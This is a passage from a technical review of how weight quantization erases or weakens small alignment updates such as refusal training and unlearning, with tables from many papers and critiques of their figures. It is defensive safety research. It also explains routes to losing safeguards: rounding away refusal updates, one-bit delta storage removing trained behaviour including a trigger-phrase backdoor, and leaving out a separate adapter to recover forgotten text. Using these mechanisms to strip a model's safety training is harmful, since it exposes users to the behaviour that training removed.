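If the weights are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the limit is

D = σ² × 2^(−2R).

Each extra bit cuts the squared error D to a quarter, which halves the typical error, √D. In the running example, σ is 0.02, so 4 bits leave an error of at least 0.02 / 2⁴ = 0.00125 per weight, over twelve times the update of 0.0001. Reducing the error to the size of the update takes log₂(0.02 / 0.0001), or about 7.6 bits per weight.

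A code can approach the limit only by encoding many weights together. With one bit per weight, joint coding can reduce the squared error to 25% of σ², while coding each weight separately leaves 36% (Stanford's *lecture 17*). The table applies both kinds of coding to the example. Its last column assumes the best possible set of fixed values for normally distributed weights. *Block-Sphere Vector Quantization* (2026) lists the errors for these sets of values.

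| Bits per weight | Typical error, ideal code | Typical error, best fixed values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0121 |
| 2 | 0.0050 | 0.0069 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 0.0037 |
| 4 | 0.00125 | 0.0019 |

The example's INT4 quantizer has a typical error of 0.0023, because its values are evenly spaced. An ideal code reaches the same error with 3.11 bits per weight instead of 4. Most of the difference arises because the quantizer uses 4 bits for every code, even though codes near zero are the most common. Entropy coding, which gives common codes shorter bit strings, could store the codes in about 3.37 bits per weight. The remaining gap of ½ log₂(2πe/12), or about a quarter of a bit, comes from rounding each weight separately to evenly spaced values. This gap stays the same for any step that is small compared with the spread of the weights.

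Real weights are only roughly normal. According to a theorem in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, no distribution needs more bits than a normal one with the same variance, so the example needs at most 7.6 bits with an ideal code.

### Components that get no bits

The theory also covers data whose parts vary by different amounts. The best code then sets one allowed error for all the parts and assigns bits only to those with a standard deviation above it, a rule called reverse water-filling, according to course slides from Linköping University. Each of those parts gets log₂(s / allowed error) bits, where s is its standard deviation. If the allowed error is 0.00125, parts with standard deviations of 0.02, 0.005 and 0.0001 get 4, 2 and 0 bits.

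An alignment update is like the smallest of these parts. Suppose a developer wants to store both the original and the updated model with an error of about 0.00125 per weight. The shortest code uses 4 bits for each original weight and none for the update, so both models have the same stored weights. The updated model's error becomes √(0.00125² + 0.0001²) = 0.001254, an increase of 0.3%. A developer choosing between quantizers by squared error would hardly notice that the update was gone.

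*Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026) applies reverse water-filling to models stored at several bit widths at once. Each higher rate lowers the allowed error, so a component that gets no bits at the lowest rate may get some at a higher one.

Under the limit, a code can lose the update but does not have to. Plain rounding has a larger error than the ideal code, yet under the dither lemma it preserves the update on average. Both results hold because the limit applies to the error in each weight, while the update survives as an average over many weights.

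Choosing the stored values to minimize squared error also preserves most of the update at 4 bits. For normally distributed weights and the best fixed values, the boundary-based approximation gives ρ = 1 − D/σ², which is 0.99 at 4 bits but 0.64 at 1 bit. Such quantizers shrink the weights slightly towards zero, and the update shrinks with them. *TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting bias in inner products, the sums of products that a layer computes, and removes it with an extra one-bit code for the leftover error.

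### Weighting the error by the inputs

Squared error treats all weights alike, but an error in a weight matters only when the layer receives an input that uses it. Quantizers such as GPTQ therefore measure the error in the layer's output on the calibration text. If Σ is the average of x xᵀ over the layer's inputs x, and the weight matrix W has a rows and n columns, the activation-weighted error is

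D = tr((W − Q(W)) Σ (W − Q(W))ᵀ) / (n × a),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries. When the inputs are uncorrelated, this amounts to multiplying each weight's squared error by the mean square of its input.

Suppose one input has a typical size of 1 on harmful requests but only 0.01 on the calibration text, while most inputs have a size of 1 on both. An update of 0.0001 to the weights on that input counts as 0.000001 in the weighted error. The original weights, with a standard deviation of 0.02, count as 0.0002, which is below the allowed error of 0.00125. An ideal code would therefore assign no bits to these weights, losing both the update and their original values. The error on the calibration text would remain small, and the damage would appear only on harmful requests.

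*Radio* (Young, 2025) moves practical quantizers closer to this ideal by assigning each group of weights between 0 and 8 bits, according to how strongly the model's output responds to changes in that group on the calibration set. Under its formula, halving a group's sensitivity lowers its allocation by one bit, so if one group gets 4 bits, an otherwise similar group with a sixteenth of the sensitivity gets none.

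*WaterSIC* (Lifar, Savkin et al., 2026) compares GPTQ with the theoretical limit. GPTQ uses the same step size for every column of the matrix, even though some inputs add much less new information than others. If half the inputs have an unpredictable part with variance 1 and the other half have one with variance 0.01, GPTQ needs about 1.4 bits per weight more than the limit, even with entropy coding. For other inputs, the gap can be arbitrarily large. *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II* (Ordentlich and Polyanskiy, 2026) also identifies equal allocation of bits as the weakness in GPTQ.

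WaterSIC uses a larger quantization step for inputs that contribute less to the layer's output, which brings it within about a quarter of a bit of the information-theoretic limit at high rates. At 4 bits, its perplexity on Llama-3.2-1B was 9.92, compared with 10.66 for GPTQ with entropy coding and 9.76 for the unquantized model.

This efficiency could harm an update that acts on rare text. In the example above, WaterSIC's steps would be ten times larger for the less informative inputs. If they were 0.08 instead of 0.008, the boundary-based approximation would give a ρ of only about 0.43 for those columns, before any adjustment for errors in other weights.

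WaterSIC also sets a column of weights to zero if its input's variance on the calibration data is less than a thousandth of the median. Lifar and colleagues report that early layers can have many such columns. Any update to those columns is lost unless the calibration data includes text that activates their inputs. Their tests cover perplexity and general accuracy, so the harm to alignment updates is predicted from the method rather than measured.

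### Storing only the update

Most of the 7.6 bits in the example describe the original weights. If the original model is already stored, a second code needs to describe only the update, whose standard deviation is 0.0001, compared with 0.02 for the original weights. The same formula then gives an error of 0.00005 per weight at one bit and 0.000025 at two. A 4-bit model with a separate one-bit update takes 5 bits per weight, plus scales.

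The simplest one-bit code stores the sign of each change and one scale for the whole matrix. Setting the scale to the average size of the changes minimizes the squared error. If the changes are normally distributed, that error is 36% of the update's squared length, compared with 25% for an ideal one-bit code. The stored update has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the real one, compared with 0.11 for the change that survives plain INT4 rounding, but its ρ is only 0.64 unless the developer raises the scale.

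Storing only the sign of each weight's change works poorly when an update leaves most weights unchanged. In Mishra and Mehreen's unlearned model, 83% of the weights did not move, but a one-bit sign cannot represent zero, so this encoding would shift those weights too. At best it would capture 17% of the update's energy. Training that freezes weights in bf16 is likely to produce such updates. Listing which weights changed, with their signs, would avoid the problem and take about 0.83 bits per weight after compression.

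Squared error can also overstate how precisely a developer needs to store an update. Shiromani examined a technique that deletes changes at random and scales up the rest to compensate. If a share p of the changes remains, the resulting noise disturbs the model's predictions by about

(1 − p) / (p × L)

times as much as the update itself changes them. Here L compares the update's effect with that of the same changes with random signs. L averaged about 1,700 for the DPO updates of several open models and 3.2 for supervised fine-tuning. Deleting 90% of the changes should therefore cause a disturbance of about 0.5% for DPO, but nearly three times the update's own effect for supervised fine-tuning. The formula matched measurements to within about a factor of two wherever the technique worked.

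Plain rounding has a similar effect because it moves a few weights by a whole step and leaves the others unchanged. OLMo-2-1B's DPO update has a typical size of 0.000017 per weight, so a step of 0.008 would change about 0.2% of the codes. Shiromani measured an L of about 1,000 for this update, and with that value the formula gives a disturbance almost half as large as the update's effect. This rough estimate suggests that 4-bit rounding could noticeably distort a very small update even when ρ is 1.

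### One-bit updates in practice

Developers first stored updates separately to save memory when running many fine-tuned versions of one model. *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) kept the original model in 16 bits and stored only the sign of each weight's change, with one scale per matrix. It then adjusted the scales on 800 short samples of web text to match the compressed model's outputs to those of the fine-tuned model. For Llama-2-7B, the stored update took 1.24 GB, compared with 13.48 GB for a second full model.

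Adjusting the scales made a large difference to some abilities. On TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, Llama-2-7B scored 39.0 and its chat version 45.3. The one-bit version of the chat model scored 41.1 before the adjustment and 45.0 after it. The one-bit method also worked on top of a 4-bit GPTQ base, scoring 42.5 on TruthfulQA and 19.9 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Quantizing the whole chat model with GPTQ gave 44.9 and 19.5. Liu, Xiao and colleagues did not measure refusals.

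Storing an update at one-bit precision can still lose a newly trained behaviour. In *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained four chat models on 100 harmful examples, then compared storing only the update in one bit with quantizing the whole model. A language model rated the harmfulness of the answers to new harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

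| Model | Before training | After training | Whole model, GPTQ | Whole model, INT8 | One-bit update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.10 | 3.34 | 3.34 | 3.35 | 1.13 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.01 | 3.69 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 1.46 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.87 | 4.68 | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.20 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.88 | 1.95 | 2.02 | 1.93 | 1.92 |

For the two Llama models, one-bit storage removed most of the harmful behaviour, while ordinary quantization preserved it. Liu, Sun and colleagues present this as a security benefit because it protects a company that lets customers fine-tune its models. But one-bit storage weakened other trained behaviour too. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B to begin its answer with a fixed sentence whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. It did so in 95% of cases after training, 94% after either form of ordinary quantization, and 9% with a one-bit update. A developer who stored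 the update from a short run of refusal training in one-bit form could therefore lose the refusals.

The scale adjustment may be partly responsible. It matches the model's outputs on calibration text, and if that text contains no harmful requests or trigger phrases, the adjustment is unlikely to preserve the behaviour they elicit. If most weights did not change in such short training runs, the sign code would also have represented the update poorly.

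One-bit storage also works poorly for very large updates. In *D-QRELO*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and found that the average change per weight grew from 0.0005 with 100,000 examples to 0.0021 with 14 million. On five heavily fine-tuned models, BitDelta lost 56% of the improvement from fine-tuning. They attribute this loss to the larger absolute error that comes with a larger update. But the error need not grow relative to the update, so larger updates must also tolerate less relative error. Shiromani's results are consistent with this, because the further supervised fine-tuning moved the weights, the less effect it had per unit of change compared with random noise.

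D-QRELO adds a correction to the signs. It subtracts the one-bit version from the real update and approximates the remainder by the product of two thin matrices. This takes 2 bits per weight, twice as many as BitDelta, and the loss fell to 6%. Thin matrices alone lost 36% with the same 2 bits. Li and colleagues expect less benefit for small updates, where simpler methods may be enough. However, the tests of short training runs suggest that small updates are not always easy to compress.

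### Keeping an adapter in 16 bits

A developer can avoid coding the update by training it as a low-rank adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. Developers usually merge this product into the weights before quantization, which exposes the update to rounding. If the adapter stays separate, the layer adds the output of the 16-bit adapter to the output of the 4-bit weights.

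An adapter's memory use depends on its rank, the width of its thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, a rank-16 adapter takes an eighth of a bit per weight, which adds about 3% to the size of a 4-bit model. A rank-128 adapter takes one bit per weight and adds 25%.

The extra computation also takes time. Liu, Xiao and colleagues measured this with rank-128 adapters on a 16-bit Llama-2-7B. Keeping the adapter separate was slower than running the merged model when there was a single fine-tuned model, but faster than running each as a full model when two or more shared one base. Most operators of one aligned model would therefore run it more slowly if they kept the adapter separate. The relative slowdown could be larger with a 4-bit base, because a rank-128 adapter is a quarter of the base's size instead of a sixteenth.

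The update has to be trained as an adapter from the start. Extracting a rank-128 adapter from the finished Llama-2-7B chat model cut its GSM8K score from 22.7 to 17.8, while the base model scored 13.6. Training at low rank can also limit what a model learns. In Li and colleagues' mathematics test, a rank-512 adapter averaged 62.1, a D-QRELO update of about the same size as the adapter averaged 71.1, and full fine-tuning averaged 75.1.

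Storing the adapter separately works better for refusal training than for unlearning, because the deployed files still contain the original weights. Anyone with those files can leave out the adapter and recover the forgotten text. In both cases, keeping the adapter intact prevents the update from being erased, but the rounding error in the 4-bit base remains and can weaken the trained behaviour by itself, as it did in the panda experiment.

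## Training updates that survive quantization

Instead of storing the update separately, a developer can try to train it so that its effect survives ordinary quantization of the whole model. The easiest change is to keep weights from freezing during training by using the 32-bit copy or stochastic rounding described earlier. Researchers have also proposed larger or more concentrated updates, losses that include simulated rounding, and safety training that starts from a quantized model. Most of these methods were designed for unlearning, so most of the evidence is forgetting scores.

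### A higher learning rate on selected modules

Zhang and colleagues proposed a remedy called SURE (Saliency-Based Unlearning with a Large Learning Rate) alongside their rebound tests. They reasoned that larger steps would carry more weights across rounding boundaries, but that large steps everywhere would damage the model. SURE keeps the usual forgetting and retain losses and trains only the modules, such as a layer's attention or feed-forward weights, that matter most to the forget set. The score of module i is the length of the forgetting loss's gradient with respect to that module's weights, measured before unlearning:

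sᵢ = ‖∇ᵢ L_forget‖.

Zhang and colleagues train only the modules that score above a threshold. They tried thresholds that select the top 10%, 5% or 1%. They settled on a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times the usual rate in their experiments.

The table shows the Books results at 4 bits.

| Method | Verbatim recall | Recall with SURE | Retained knowledge | Retained with SURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 17.9 | 0.0 | 51.9 | 46.2 |
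| Gradient ascent + KL penalty | 75.6 | 16.4 | 51.3 | 35.5 |
| NPO + retain training | 66.0 | 0.0 | 53.2 | 43.2 |
| NPO + KL penalty | 70.9 | 16.1 | 50.4 | 34.9 |
| Retrained model, for comparison | 13.6 | | 62.0 | |

SURE prevented the rebound in verbatim recall for all four methods, but it lowered retained knowledge by 6 to 16 points. With a KL penalty, most of that loss appeared only after quantization. For NPO, SURE lowered retained knowledge by 1.5 points at 16 bits and by 15.5 at 4 bits.

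The privacy scores are less encouraging. Three of the four SURE models had leakage scores between −48 and −59 at 4 bits, close to the original model's −60, so an outsider could still tell that they had trained on the novels. The exception was gradient ascent with retain training, at −6.3, but at 16 bits that model's score fell from 6.7 to 0.0 on trivia questions and from 35.1 to 0.2 on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 22.8 to 29.2. The 0.2 is probably a proportion, meaning 20%, because 0.2% would be far worse than guessing on a multiple-choice test. A fall to 20% would still be a large loss.

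On News, unlearning with SURE was weaker even before quantization. For NPO with retain training, verbatim recall at 16 bits was 23.4 with SURE and 0.3 without it. After 4-bit rounding, it was 21.1 with SURE and 33.2 without it. The SURE model's recall was stable and close to the retrained model's 18.5, but its leakage score was −99.6, almost the same as the original model's.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the whole model at the higher learning rate on Books. Retained knowledge fell to 1.6 or less for three of the four methods, so those three needed module selection. For the fourth, NPO with retain training, full training scored higher than SURE on retained knowledge (54.2 against 46.1) but lower on trivia.

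### Layers that matter little to the retain set

SURE's score ignores how much a module matters to the knowledge that should stay. In their method FOM-UL, Ranjan and colleagues score each layer by the ratio

‖∇ L_forget‖ / (‖∇ L_retain‖ + ε),

where both gradients are taken with respect to the layer's weights and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high ratio marks a layer in which changes affect the forget set much more than the retain set. The method trains a few of the highest-scoring layers and adds the next one if the model still remembers too much. Its loss combines forgetting, ordinary training on the retain set and a term that pushes the outputs away from the original model's.

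Ranjan and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU's questions about world facts. The table converts their scores to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | Forget-set recall, unquantized | 8 bits | 4 bits | Retained knowledge, unquantized | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.0 | not given | not given | 29.0 | not given |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 42.4 | 53.2 | 59.4 | 20.7 | 16.7 |
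| NPO + retain training | 20.6 | 31.2 | 36.8 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| NPO with SURE | 16.0 | 20.6 | 24.2 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| FOM-UL | 12.4 | 20.4 | 24.4 | 29.0 | 20.4 |

At 4 bits, FOM-UL and SURE did equally well on forgetting, and FOM-UL kept slightly more of the retained knowledge. But quantization had doubled FOM-UL's forget-set recall and removed most of its lead in retained knowledge. FOM-UL takes much less time and memory than full training. On Llama-2, it took 20 minutes and 8 GB of GPU memory, compared with 4 hours and 16 GB for gradient ascent.

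The figures need replication. Two thirds of FOM-UL's rise in recall had already appeared at 8 bits, where other studies found almost no rebound. The original model also has the same four scores on each of four datasets, including TOFU, News and Books, which is very unlikely if the scores were measured separately.

### Low-rank adapters merged before quantization

Abitante and colleagues train low-rank adapters with the usual unlearning losses, then merge them into the original weights W₀ and quantize the result:

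W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA,

where B and A are the adapter's thin matrices, r is its rank and α is a scaling constant. They argue that the low rank limits damage to the model, which allows learning rates of 10⁻⁴ or more, and that the larger changes then cross rounding boundaries.

An update of a given total length has the same root-mean-square size per weight at any rank, so low rank does not itself make the change to each weight larger. Any increase has to come from the learning rate and α, and it can be modest. For example, if the entries of both thin matrices are typically about 0.01, the rank r is 16 and α equals r, the entries of the update are about √16 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0004. That is four times the update in the running example but only 5% of the 4-bit step. Abitante and colleagues do not report update sizes or the share of codes that changed.

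Their main comparison also shows no rebound that the adapters could prevent. The table gives verbatim recall at 16 and 4 bits, then retained knowledge at 4 bits.

| Data and method | Recall, full training | Recall, adapter | Retained, full training | Retained, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, gradient ascent + retain training | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| Books, gradient ascent + KL penalty | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.1 | 44.1 | 50.3 |
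| Books, NPO + retain training | 54.6 → 41.2 | 22.7 → 20.3 | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| Books, NPO + KL penalty | 51.4 → 38.7 | 16.8 → 17.0 | 48.5 | 42.0 |
| News, gradient ascent + retain training | 52.2 → 42.1 | 46.5 → 40.2 | 40.1 | 44.8 |
| News, gradient ascent + KL penalty | 49.0 → 43.4 | 52.3 → 41.7 | 44.2 | 47.8 |
| News, NPO + retain training | 26.9 → 23.9 | 46.4 → 37.8 | 44.0 | 46.4 |
| News, NPO + KL penalty | 24.0 → 22.1 | 35.7 → 28.2 | 44.8 | 40.0 |

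Recall stayed the same or fell in every fully trained model, but several of them had little forgetting to undo. The quantized original scored 46.4 on News, and the two versions trained with gradient ascent scored 42.1 and 43.4.

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) applied NF4 to 150 unlearned models and found that measures of how well they reproduce the forget set fell in many of them, so a missing rebound is not unusual. A test of a remedy therefore has to show first that the untreated model rebounds.

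At 4 bits, the adapters improved retained knowledge in five of the eight comparisons. The best result was on Books, for gradient ascent with a KL penalty, where retained knowledge was close to the quantized original's 51.1 and privacy leakage was −5.9 instead of −25.7. However, the model scored 0.0 on questions about the novels, whereas a model that never saw them can answer some by guessing or from the fan wiki. For NPO on News, the adapters produced much less forgetting than full training did.

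### Pushing internal representations away

Like the methods above, *KUDA* chooses which weights to train. Those methods change the probability of the text, while *KUDA* changes the model's internal activations. It first uses causal tracing to find where the model stores facts. Causal tracing adds noise to the input so that the model gets an answer wrong, then restores one component's activations at a time to see which component brings back the right answer. *KUDA* then selects four layers whose feed-forward parts strongly affect the answer and trains one matrix in each layer.

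The loss pushes the activations on forget-set text away from their original values, and a second term limits how far they move. Before each step, the method removes the parts of the update that would affect the retain set. If x is a layer's input from retain-set text, an update with x × ΔW = 0 leaves the layer's output on x unchanged. The method relaxes this condition because the layer's inputs from the two sets share some directions.

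| Test | Measure | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Verbatim recall | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Books | Forget-set knowledge | 26.7 | 29.3 | 16.7 |
| Books | Retained knowledge | 62.0 | 64.6 | 48.0 |
| News | Verbatim recall | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.9 |
| News | Retained knowledge | 53.1 | 53.2 | 49.1 |
| WMDP, Llama-3.1-8B | Hazardous knowledge | 26.3 | 26.6 | 25.2 |
| WMDP, Llama-3.1-8B | General knowledge (MMLU) | 60.6 | 59.6 | 52.9 |

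The forgetting held at both bit widths. Most of the 14-point loss of retained knowledge on Books probably comes from Zhang and colleagues' kind of 4-bit rounding, since quantization lowered their original Books model's score by about 16 points without any unlearning. Privacy on Books did get worse, with the size of the leakage score rising from 16.6 to 28.7.

*KUDA* did not quantize any rival methods, so its results show that the method is stable but not that it is more stable than others. Causal tracing took about two to three hours per model, and the developer can reuse its results for later unlearning requests. Ten epochs on Books took four and a half hours including tracing, an hour less than gradient ascent.

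### Margins on the model's outputs

Mishra and Mehreen designed their method, QUAIL, specifically for quantization. It adds a penalty when the unlearned model's logits, the scores it gives each possible next word before converting them to probabilities, stay too close to the original model's. For K possible words, with original logits z and new logits z′, the penalty is

L_margin = (1/K) × Σ max(0, m/2 − |z′ₖ − zₖ|).

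The constant m stands in for a rounding step. Mishra and Mehreen set it to 1, so the penalty disappears once every logit has moved by at least 0.5. The full objective is

α × L_forget + (1 − α) × L_retain + γ × L_margin.

The formula as written can't describe the runs with α = 5 and α = 20, because those values would give the retain loss a negative weight.

Because a logit depends on many weights, it can change a lot even when each weight changes too little to cross a rounding boundary, contrary to what the idea assumes. If 5,000 weights each move by 0.0001 and their inputs have size 1 and line up with the update, the output moves by 0.5, although each change is only an eightieth of the 4-bit step. The penalty can also disappear without the model forgetting anything. Adding 0.5 to all the logits satisfies the margin but leaves every word's probability unchanged, because the probabilities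 depend only on the differences between logits.

The results on News show no clear benefit at 4 bits. All the unlearned models in the table used gradient ascent with retain training.

| Setting | Recall, 16 bits | Recall, 4 bits | Retained, 16 bits | Retained, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.2 | 36.2 | 53.9 | 47.7 |
| No margin penalty | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.7 | 49.0 |
| α = 1, γ = 1 | 0.0 | 24.2 | 12.7 | 45.6 |
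| α = 5, γ = 1 | 0.0 | 32.9 | 31.5 | 47.3 |
| α = 5, γ = 8 | 26.1 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| α = 20, γ = 20 | 33.6 | 37.0 | 45.6 | 48.2 |

Across ten settings with the penalty, recall at 4 bits ranged from 24.2 to 37.0. Only one setting had lower recall than the model without the penalty, by 0.2 points. Mishra and Mehreen single out the setting α = 5 and γ = 8 for its near-zero privacy leakage at 16 bits, but at 4 bits its leakage was −99.8 and its recall was almost as high as the quantized original's. A second test, on Twitter posts, can't show whether quantization undoes forgetting, because the unlearned models' recall (16.4 to 17.7) was no lower than the original model's (16.2).

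MASC (margin self-correction), a different margin-based method from Di Gennaro and colleagues, did better. On News, its verbatim recall rose from 1.1 at 16 bits to 5.8 at 4 bits, while NPO with a KL penalty reached 39.4 in the same test. On Books, MASC's verbatim recall stayed at 0.9. Its forget-set knowledge on News rose by 9.4 points to 28.8, still below the quantized retrained model's 35.4. The comparison covers only forgetting, so it doesn't show how much retained knowledge MASC keeps at 4 bits.

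### Training against simulated rounding

A more direct approach is to round the weights during unlearning and train the rounded model to forget as well. *DurableUn* minimizes

−L_f(θ) − α × L_f(Q(θ)) + λ × L_r(θ),

where θ stands for the weights, Q(θ) for their 4-bit versions, and L_f and L_r for the ordinary training losses on the forget and retain sets. The minus signs make the first two terms gradient ascent, once on the unrounded model and once on the rounded one. The straight-through estimator carries the gradient of the second term through the rounding.

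The rounded term is off for the first 100 of 300 steps and reaches its full weight, α, at step 200. The developer sets α, and λ is normally α + 1. Training updates only small adapters and keeps the base model frozen in NF4, but the simulated rounding has to cover all the linear layers. Rounding only the adapters during training left the model answering 16.9% of forget-set questions at simulated 4 bits, compared with 4.4% for the full version. The full version took 37 minutes on one GPU, compared with 8 minutes for gradient ascent.

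The table gives accuracy on TOFU as a proportion. SalUn is an unlearning method that changes only the weights with large forgetting gradients.

| Method | Forget set, 16 bits | Retain set, 16 bits | Forget set, simulated 8 bits | Forget set, simulated 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.028 | 0.521 | 0.000 | 0.262 |
| GradDiff | 0.008 | 0.510 | 0.000 | 0.151 |
| SalUn | 0.011 | 0.541 | 0.000 | 0.051 |
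| NPO | 0.636 | 0.624 | 0.000 | 0.613 |
| DurableUn, α = 1 | 0.275 | 0.317 | not given | 0.060 |
| DurableUn, α = 3 | 0.040 | 0.045 | 0.000 | 0.044 |

*DurableUn* concludes that forgetting, utility and robustness conflict, meaning that no tested configuration meets all three of its criteria: a forget accuracy of at most 0.05 at 16 bits, a retain accuracy of at least 0.50, and a forget accuracy of at most 0.05 at 4 bits. It gives a "durability certificate" to models whose forget accuracy stays below a limit at all three precisions, and only the version with α = 3 qualified with every random seed.

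The certified model answers only 4.5% of the retain-set questions and 4.0% of the forget-set questions, so it has lost almost everything it learned from either set. *DurableUn* calls the result an existence proof and recommends α = 1 for practical use, but at 16 bits the α = 1 model still answers 27.5% of the questions it should have forgotten. The objective has no term that protects retained knowledge in the rounded model. Adding one would be an obvious test, although the certified model's utility had already collapsed before rounding.

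One of the three SalUn runs that used the settings from the original SalUn paper met all three conditions, which is an exception to the claimed conflict. It had a forget accuracy of 0.013, a retain accuracy of 0.564 and a 4-bit forget accuracy of 0.044. The average 4-bit forget accuracy across the three runs was 0.052, just over the limit. These results are better evidence that robustness varies between runs than that the three goals are incompatible.

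The 8-bit scores in *DurableUn*, which the paper interprets as proof that INT8 is harmless, can't be right. Every method scores 0.000 at 8 bits, including four that failed to make the model forget. One of these, NPO, leaves a model that answers more than 60% of the forget-set questions at both 16 and 4 bits. The simulation used one global scale at 8 bits but a separate scale for each row at 4 bits, so a few large weights may have made the 8-bit quantization step too coarse for the model to work at all.

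In a more realistic test, the 4-bit rebound disappeared. The adapters were merged into the weights, and the bitsandbytes library quantized the whole model.

| Method | Forget set, merged, 16 bits | INT8 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.070 | 0.110 | 0.014 |
| GradDiff | 0.043 | 0.071 | 0.003 |
| SalUn | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| DurableUn, α = 3 | 0.042 | 0.045 | 0.043 |

NF4 lowered the forget accuracy of all three ordinary methods. Without the matching retain scores, it is unclear whether the forgetting held or NF4 damaged the models. In either case, a developer who deploys merged NF4 models gains nothing from the DurableUn loss in this test and gives up nearly all the retained knowledge.

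The trade-off was less severe on a simpler dataset of facts about ten historical figures. With α = 1, retain accuracy was 0.788, and forget accuracy was 0.195 at 16 bits and 0.057 at simulated 4 bits. Plain gradient ascent gave lower forget accuracy at both precisions (0.110 and 0.030), and its retain accuracy was still 0.717.

### Flatter minima

*DurableUn* also offers a geometric reason for the conflict. A small update that raises the forgetting loss a great deal must cross steep ground. If the loss rises by M over a distance d, its slope is at least M/d somewhere along the way, and if the curvature never exceeds L, the slope at the end is at least M/d − L × d. Rounding then moves the weights by a distance δ, which can change the loss by at most

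slope × δ + (L/2) × δ².

This inequality sets a maximum on how much rounding can change the loss. *DurableUn* treats that maximum as a minimum and concludes that a steep slope must make the forgotten text return. That doesn't follow, because rounding could move the weights in a direction that hardly changes the loss.

Flatness can still matter on average. If the rounding errors are independent of one another and average to zero, the effect of the slope averages to zero too, and the expected change in the loss is about

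(step² / 24) × (sum of the curvatures along all the weights).

Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on the text it is meant to forget. If training stops near a sharp peak in that loss, the curvatures are mostly negative, so a random displacement of the weights from rounding tends to lower the loss and make the text more probable again. Where the loss is flatter, the same displacement has less effect. The expected effect scales with the square of the quantization step, so at 8 bits it is about 1/290 of the effect at 4 bits.

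The calculation applies to updates that survive in the weights. Flatness helps much less if rounding erases the update, because the weights then move back along the training path towards a model that still retains the text. A developer should therefore measure ρ before choosing a flatness method.

A fine-tuning test of DurableUn doesn't establish that flatter training helps. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on unrelated instructions, forget accuracy rose from 0.028 to 0.436 for gradient ascent and fell from 0.040 to 0.000 for the certified DurableUn model. But the DurableUn model could hardly answer retain-set questions either, so its low forget accuracy could reflect a flat minimum or general damage.

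### Would the gains remain with 32-bit weights?

Many unlearning trainers store weights in bf16, which freezes most of them. A method that outperforms such a trainer may do so only by unfreezing those weights. SURE is a clear example because it raises the learning rate. The next table applies Yuan and Yuan's rule for frozen weights to the running example and the learning rates that Zhang and colleagues tried.

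| Learning rate | Largest weight that can move | Share of the example's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 (usual) | 0.0039 | 15% |
| 0.00005 | 0.016 | 57% |
| 0.0001 (SURE) | 0.031 | 88% |
| 0.0002 | 0.063 | 100% |

At the usual learning rate, all the weights that move stay inside the example's INT4 zero cell. At SURE's learning rate, within the modules it trains, they spread over about nine codes, and many can cross boundaries. Yuan and Yuan got a similar benefit on News by changing only the write-back. Both experiments used the MUSE trainer, but the quantizers and the amount of forgetting differed. SURE might therefore still help a trainer that does not freeze weights, though it has not yet been compared with one.

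The baseline in Mishra and Mehreen's tests was probably frozen too. They found that 83% of its weights had not changed at all, almost exactly the share that Yuan and Yuan measured with the MUSE trainer on the same articles. Mishra and Mehreen describe their training as bf16 mixed precision, which often implies a 32-bit copy of the weights, but the unchanged weights suggest that they didn't keep one.

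Merged adapters largely avoid freezing because small steps accumulate in the adapter's thin matrices, and the trainer rounds their sum to bf16 only once, when merging the adapter into the model. For a weight near 0.02, the total update must exceed 0.00006, whereas in ordinary bf16 training each step must exceed that amount. If this is why adapters survive quantization better, keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights would give full training the same advantage. Adapters might still show the gains in retained knowledge that Abitante and colleagues report, since the fully trained models in that study did not rebound.

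Freezing may not explain every rebound. Ranjan and colleagues describe their unquantized models as 32-bit, but NPO's recall still rose from 20.6 to 36.8. If those models were also trained in 32 bits, something other than freezing raised the recall. The simulated rebound in *DurableUn* must also have a different cause, because it came from rounding the adapters themselves.

A fair test of any of these methods would give the baseline a 32-bit copy of the weights and its own tuned learning rate, then compare models that unlearned the target material equally well at 16 bits. If the models aren't matched at 16 bits, a method can look robust because it removed far too much, or because it removed so little that quantization had nothing to restore.

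### Safety training for quantized models

For refusals, the problem often arises when fine-tuning comes after quantization rather than before it. An operator quantizes an aligned model and then fine-tunes it for a particular task, usually with adapters. *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* finds that quantized models lose their safety training more easily during this fine-tuning. It attributes the loss to rounding error, which shifts the model away from safe behaviour before fine-tuning starts and then distorts the fine-tuning itself.

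*Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* proposes a remedy called ExSQF. It corrects the initial shift by setting the adapters' starting values from the rounding error, combined with a projection onto a safety matrix. After fine-tuning, a refinement step corrects the deviation in the path. The paper reports that ExSQF restores safety better than an existing method for full-precision models and preserves task performance.

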